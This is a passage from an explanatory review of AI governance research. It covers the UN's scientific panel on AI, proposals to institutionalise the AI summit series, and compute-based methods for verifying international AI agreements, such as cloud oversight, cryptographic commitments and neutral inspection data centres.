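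The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They produce an annual summary that covers opportunities as well as risks, leaves out military uses and does not tell governments which policies to choose. Bengio's report continues separately, so the two together roughly match the pair of reports that Pouget and colleagues described.

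In May 2025, while the UN was still negotiating, AIGI published its own proposal for the panel, subtitled *Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy*. To balance the two, the General Assembly let governments appoint the experts but not write their findings. The Oxford papers' contribution is hard to judge, because the UN's own advisory board was working on international AI governance before either paper appeared.

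### The plan for the summits

The AI Summit Series was improvised at first. In the Just Security interview, Trager said that with another summit six months away, leaders could finish what they had left undone, but they could also put off difficult decisions. He wanted the next summits to check whether companies had turned their safety policies into real procedures.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set out how to give the series a lasting structure. Trager is the senior author of the memo. Its 30 authors include staff of Google DeepMind and Chinese research institutes, and they state that not all of them agree with every recommendation. They credit the early summits with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and with safety commitments from companies on several continents. They want the series to keep focusing on the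 most capable systems because no other forum specialises in them. However, the early hosts had expertise in AI safety, and later ones might not.

The memo makes six recommendations. Five each address one design element: hosting, the secretariat (the staff who organise the summits), participants, the agenda and frequency. The sixth concerns relations with other bodies. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reviewed progress in July 2026 in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The table compares the memo with their review.

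| Element | Recommendation in 2025 | Reason | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Countries bid to host, and regions take turns | Bidders have to show commitment and resources, and rotation spreads the role | Hosts known through 2028 |
| Secretariat | A small permanent team works with each host's staff | Knowledge carries over without a large bureaucracy | Still ad hoc |
| Participants | Leading AI countries and companies discuss advanced AI (Track 1), and a wider group discusses public benefits (Track 2) | A small group can make decisions, and a wide one brings in more views | Not in place |
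| Agenda | The past, present and next hosts plan together | Work continues between summits, and hosts keep some freedom | Hosts still decide |
| Frequency | Annual summits, with technical meetings in between | Leaders stay involved, and experts can respond to new developments | Summits about a year apart, but no regular technical meetings |
| Other bodies | Regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | The UN adds legitimacy, and the institutes add technical knowledge | The UN has started its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

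Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months, then settle the rules for participation within a year. Eighteen months later, governments had named only the hosts. The 2026 update again calls for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

The summits did become annual, but de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, came to want them more often. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*, de Zoete argued after the Paris summit of February 2025 for summits every six months, because companies were now releasing new models every quarter.

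The two-track plan also has a problem with membership. The memo suggests choosing Track 1 countries by their AI capabilities, concentration of expert talent, rules for AI, and jurisdiction over leading developers. Its tentative list contains 15 countries and the EU, with none from Africa or Latin America. Only Track 1 members could host, yet Switzerland, which will host in 2027, is not on the list. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues also recommend neutral venues, and Switzerland clearly fits that description. Governments would probably have to relax either the membership criteria or the rule about hosts.

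### Paris, Delhi and the missing secretariat

Much of what the memo had warned about happened at the next two summits. In Paris, the organisers gave little attention to Bengio's newly released report, and their leaked draft statement barely mentioned the aims of the Bletchley summit, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The Delhi summit was far larger, with 300,000 attendees according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), whereas Bletchley was a closed event.

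*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes complaints that companies had too much influence at the Delhi summit and that organisers physically excluded civil society groups. The Delhi Declaration sets out principles but no way to hold anyone to them, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026).

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wanted a secretariat whose jobs would include tracking what governments and companies have promised. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has now pledged in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to follow progress on commitments from past and future summits. That could work reasonably well for public promises, though an outside group cannot require governments to report to it.

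ITU's 2025 governance report also has a section on formalising the summit series, but AIGI lists the report among its own publications, so it is weaker support than an independent report would be.

### Broad forums and small ones

The two-track plan stems from a choice between UN bodies, which admit every country, and small groups of countries with advanced AI. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues argue that universal membership makes decisions more legitimate but tends to weaken them. In the Just Security interview, Trager said that states want to be included, whether in broad forums or in narrow ones that leave others out.

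His remarks on arms control support the case for small groups. He knew of no convincing example of major powers limiting a technology when they had no military substitute for it. The United States, for instance, already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. If that pattern holds, an agreement on advanced AI depends mostly on the few states that have it. Those states would also need a way to check one another's compliance, because a government can deny using a restricted AI system far more easily than it can deny a nuclear explosion.

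The case for broad forums starts with the countries without advanced AI, many of which, Trager said, fear being left behind and having no say. He said international standards could also shut them out if they were hard to meet. He thought the remedy was more governance, with the kind of help for poorer countries' regulators that the aviation and shipping bodies provide. He could not see how most countries would get access to the technology or a voice in its development without a global framework. DFRLab adds that the UN's dialogue, with its scientific panel, is well placed to develop shared safety frameworks and measurable indicators.

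Small groups can also leave out a country they need. China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could discourage Chinese participation in the summits. Housing a secretariat at the OECD would raise the same problem.

Informal summits and a UN forum now both exist. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) reports that the UN held the first full session of its Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and plans the next for New York in May 2027. Neither kind of forum can do much about a major power that does not want to be bound. The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which Brookings reads as a sign that it may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global bodies. An informal summit therefore has a better chance than a UN process of keeping the United States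 involved, but this also limits what the summit can ask for. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote in 2025 that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design, and the slow progress since then suggests they were right.

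## Overseeing compute and verifying agreements (2024 to 2026)

An agreement between rivals is of little use if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. The certification proposal left most of the checking to national regulators. From 2024, Trager and his co-authors took up the harder problem of how one state could check what happens inside another state's data centres, starting with the hardware.

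### Why hardware comes first

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-wrote, argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Regulators can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. A government that tracks compute can learn who can build powerful models, influence who gets that ability, and enforce its rules.

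Data and algorithms are harder to oversee than compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, and its owner can hardly prove that no copy exists. Controlling algorithms would mean controlling the people who know them. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a few firms dominate the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A cyber weapon, by contrast, might need only a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

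But chips are general-purpose. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, and spies may learn which chips it contains, but neither reliably reveals what the chips are computing.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips, so the companies that own the chips could help oversee how they are used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), another paper Trager co-wrote, proposes that these companies secure the systems they host, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

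Providers already hold much of the information they would need, because they bill for it. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days and keeps them 40 per cent busy. The provider can multiply these figures to get a total of about 10^25 FLOP, without reading any of the customer's data or code.

It is harder to tell what the operations were for, because training a model and answering users' questions can use the same amount of compute. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could distinguish the two using technical data that they mostly already have. Harack and colleagues, citing that paper, stress that this is very difficult to do reliably, even when the customer is not hiding anything. Splitting a training run among several providers would make it even harder.

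Cloud oversight can help a government enforce its own rules, but it is less useful to a foreign rival, which would have to trust a company that answers to the government being inspected.

### Which agreements states could check

The 2025 report addresses that case. Trager is the second of its 27 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution and do not all endorse every claim. The table gives the report's estimates for an example of each type of agreement.

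| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
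| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and stopping dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and using models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on weapons with AI on board | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are limited mainly by concerns about what happens afterwards. The sender wants assurance that the recipient will not resell the chips or divert them to its army, and the recipient may suspect sabotage. When the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials worried that the technology might let the United States disable their weapons.

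Agreements to pool money and equipment look easy to verify because international institutions usually give their members enough information to see where those resources went. The most ambitious version, in which states agree to pursue the riskiest AI only in one shared project, would be harder to verify because states would have to check that nobody was running a competing project, which is as hard as regulating data centres.

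Emergency systems have a political problem as well as a technical one, because a switch that lets other countries shut down a dangerous AI system could also let an enemy shut down a useful one. Giving every state a veto would prevent that, but states might then never use the switch.

Weapons are the worst case, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary defeat it. Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone's computer could not fire without a human, its owner could update the software the next day. Harack and colleagues describe a possible remedy. Both sides would watch an approved model being loaded, and the device would later produce a fingerprint of the model it holds, perhaps even from battlefield wreckage. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware.

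These estimates rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so watching only the largest sites is not enough.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute may soon produce a much more capable model.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

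A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. However, the assumptions do not cover political will. Verification in data centres would require states to spend years building the system, and Harack and colleagues accept that AI computations will stay largely unverifiable without that effort.

### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

Inspectors tend to learn more than they need to verify an agreement. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. Concern about exposing sensitive information also helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, since inspectors would have needed access to the biotechnology industry and its trade secrets.

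The report's main proposal is to let computers do most of the inspecting, since code can be written to reveal only a result and a machine's memory can be wiped. The proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from files. A commitment does not reveal the file, but any change to the file would produce a different string. If a state hands over commitments today and the files next year, its rival can recalculate the strings and confirm that the files are the originals.

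There are two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips from Nvidia and others that hides data even from the machine's operator and certifies which code ran. The other uses new network hardware that records the traffic for the inspected state and sends commitments about it to the other side. States could use both, so that cheating would require defeating two independent systems.

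In either case, the checking happens in a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and guard, preferably in a third country. The inspected state sends its records there in encrypted form. The other state supplies the tests, which it may also want to keep secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass them. Both sides learn the results, and the machines then delete the records.

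This is more intrusive than certification, which would check a country's regulators and laws. Harack and colleagues expect inspecting states to prefer direct checks, which are more reliable, and inspected states to prefer indirect checks, which let them protect their secrets. They do not take a side, but they suggest that reliability and secrecy conflict less than they used to, because cryptography can confirm that a rule was followed without disclosing much else. This matters for the race models, in which learning that a rival is close behind can make both sides less careful, because a check can confirm compliance without revealing how close the rival is.

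### Following one violation

Suppose two rivals agree to cap the compute used to train any one model. One wants to exceed the cap secretly, so it splits a huge training run into 1,000 jobs and declares each as a small, separate model.

Inspectors have already visited the cheating state's declared data centres, checked the equipment and its connections, and installed sensors that would detect tampering. As the jobs run, the network hardware sends commitments to the rival. The rival picks some jobs at random to check only after it has received the commitments, so the cheating state cannot prepare clean records for the jobs that will be checked.

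The state must now produce the records of the chosen jobs. Altered records will not match the commitments, and a refusal to produce them is a warning sign. If the state sends the true records, the neutral data centre can test whether each "new" model really began from scratch, which means from random numbers. The rules can require developers to declare a source for these numbers that others can check. Nearly all of the 1,000 jobs fail the test because they began from the partly trained model that earlier jobs had produced.

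The rival needs to check only a small fraction of jobs. If it examines 1 in 100, the chance that all 1,000 pieces escape detection is about 0.004 per cent, rising to 37 per cent if it examines 1 in 1,000. These figures optimistically assume that the test always recognises a piece. Repeating a training run on the same data gives slightly different results because of hardware noise, and a developer might try to hide cheating within that variation.

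The inspected state keeps its training data, algorithms and finished models secret, but reveals where its declared data centres are and what hardware they contain. Even that may be too much to reveal about military chips, so Harack and colleagues suggest sealing small data centres inside shipping containers, inspecting them once, and letting the owner move them to secret locations while the containers continue to report. They call the idea highly speculative. For instance, a rival might locate a container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and noting when the container's sensors register it.

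If the automated tests are inconclusive, the two sides could send in a human assessor, who would inspect the records and report only whether they show compliance. An assessor would remember what they had seen, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years.

Two weaknesses remain. First, if checks happen after training, a forbidden model already exists when it is discovered. One remedy is to encrypt the model with keys from both states as it leaves the training hardware, so its owner cannot use it until it passes the checks. Second, commitments do not help with a data centre that the state never declared, so the rival has to rely on satellites, electricity data, chip records and spies.

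### What does not exist yet

Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install the network devices in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock of chips. Confirming that a finished advanced chip has no hidden circuits requires destroying it, so rivals would have to watch each other's chips being made, but companies such as TSMC and Nvidia guard their manufacturing processes closely. Simpler devices avoid this problem because the two sides can inspect them or make them together in older factories.

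Verifying rules for data centres would take "a few years" of serious effort overall. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about how expensive and difficult it would be to fit the network devices at scale. Maintenance could add a good deal to the cost, since AI chips often fail and an inspector might have to watch each replacement.

The neutral data centre is the most doubtful part. It would hold the secrets of several great powers in one building, and no publicly known method could secure it against the best state hackers. Harack and colleagues call its feasibility a crux for the whole field. Today's confidential computing would not protect it well enough, and Nvidia does not claim that the version on its Hopper chips can withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

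Existing tools may be enough for less sensitive work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data. Harack argues that companies and regulators could already use the method widely. The result is encouraging for domestic oversight, but cooperative partners are a much easier test than a state determined to cheat.

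The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has continued the hardware work. In April 2026 it published *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their subjects correspond to two of the gaps above: chips that rivals cannot inspect, and the need for network records that both sides can believe.

### Building the tools with a rival

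Both sides have to trust the equipment, so it makes sense for them to develop some of it together. American and Soviet scientists did this for nuclear verification during the Cold War. Before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, engineers spent years developing equipment to show that missiles leaving a Soviet factory were a permitted type.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Trager also co-wrote, examines which research is safe to share. Its criteria include whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared safety protocols as suitable areas for cooperation.

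Harack points out that a test for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to answer questions about biological weapons, may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Rivals could therefore develop the testing machinery in the open while each keeps its own questions secret. Publishing the machinery would also let outsiders look for flaws, and Harack and colleagues suggest paying large rewards to anyone who finds one.

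### Is there enough time?

The case for feasibility is that verification would mostly rely on familiar methods. Banks and websites already depend on the same cryptography, arms inspectors have monitored far more sensitive sites than data centres, and states can begin with the newest chips and extend coverage later. Verification has only ever had to make cheating so risky that a state would rather comply.

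Other researchers reach broadly similar conclusions using different approaches. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues rely less on people, because a government can staff a secret project with loyalists and keep inspectors away from anyone who might talk. But they agree that methods relying on people are valuable until the hardware is ready, because they are quick to set up.

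*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could use current technology to enforce limits on training, although they see no political will for it yet. The Oxford report, which Aaron Scher also co-wrote, is more cautious about timing and rates rules for data centres as unverifiable in 2025.

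The two can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of agreement. A state that has agreed to stop large-scale training can show it by letting others count its chips, rearrange them or watch it switch them off, none of which exposes secrets. The elaborate system in the Oxford report is for states that want to keep training and using advanced models, including military ones, while proving that they are following detailed rules. Harack and colleagues leave out powering down chips on a large scale because it would badly damage a country's AI industry. So a stricter agreement may be quicker to verify but much harder to persuade states to accept.

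The more serious objection is algorithmic progress, which is already making the 2023 licensing thresholds outdated. As algorithms improve, a hidden data centre too small to matter today could eventually train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. According to the Oxford report, detailed monitoring can cover small jobs as well as large ones, so states could lower the cap without rebuilding the system. This is a good answer for chips under monitoring, but it does not help with older chips and gaming hardware that the agreement leaves out, or with models that anyone can download and modify using little compute.

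MIRI's answer is to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That addresses the cause, but research is hard to monitor, which is why Trager and his co-authors turned to compute. Researchers can work on a better algorithm almost anywhere, and Harack and colleagues think that monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible.

Delay makes each of these problems worse. In July 2025 a robust system was estimated to be a few years away, given serious effort. In April 2026 Harack still estimated that a more complete system was a few years away, and said that serious efforts still needed to begin.
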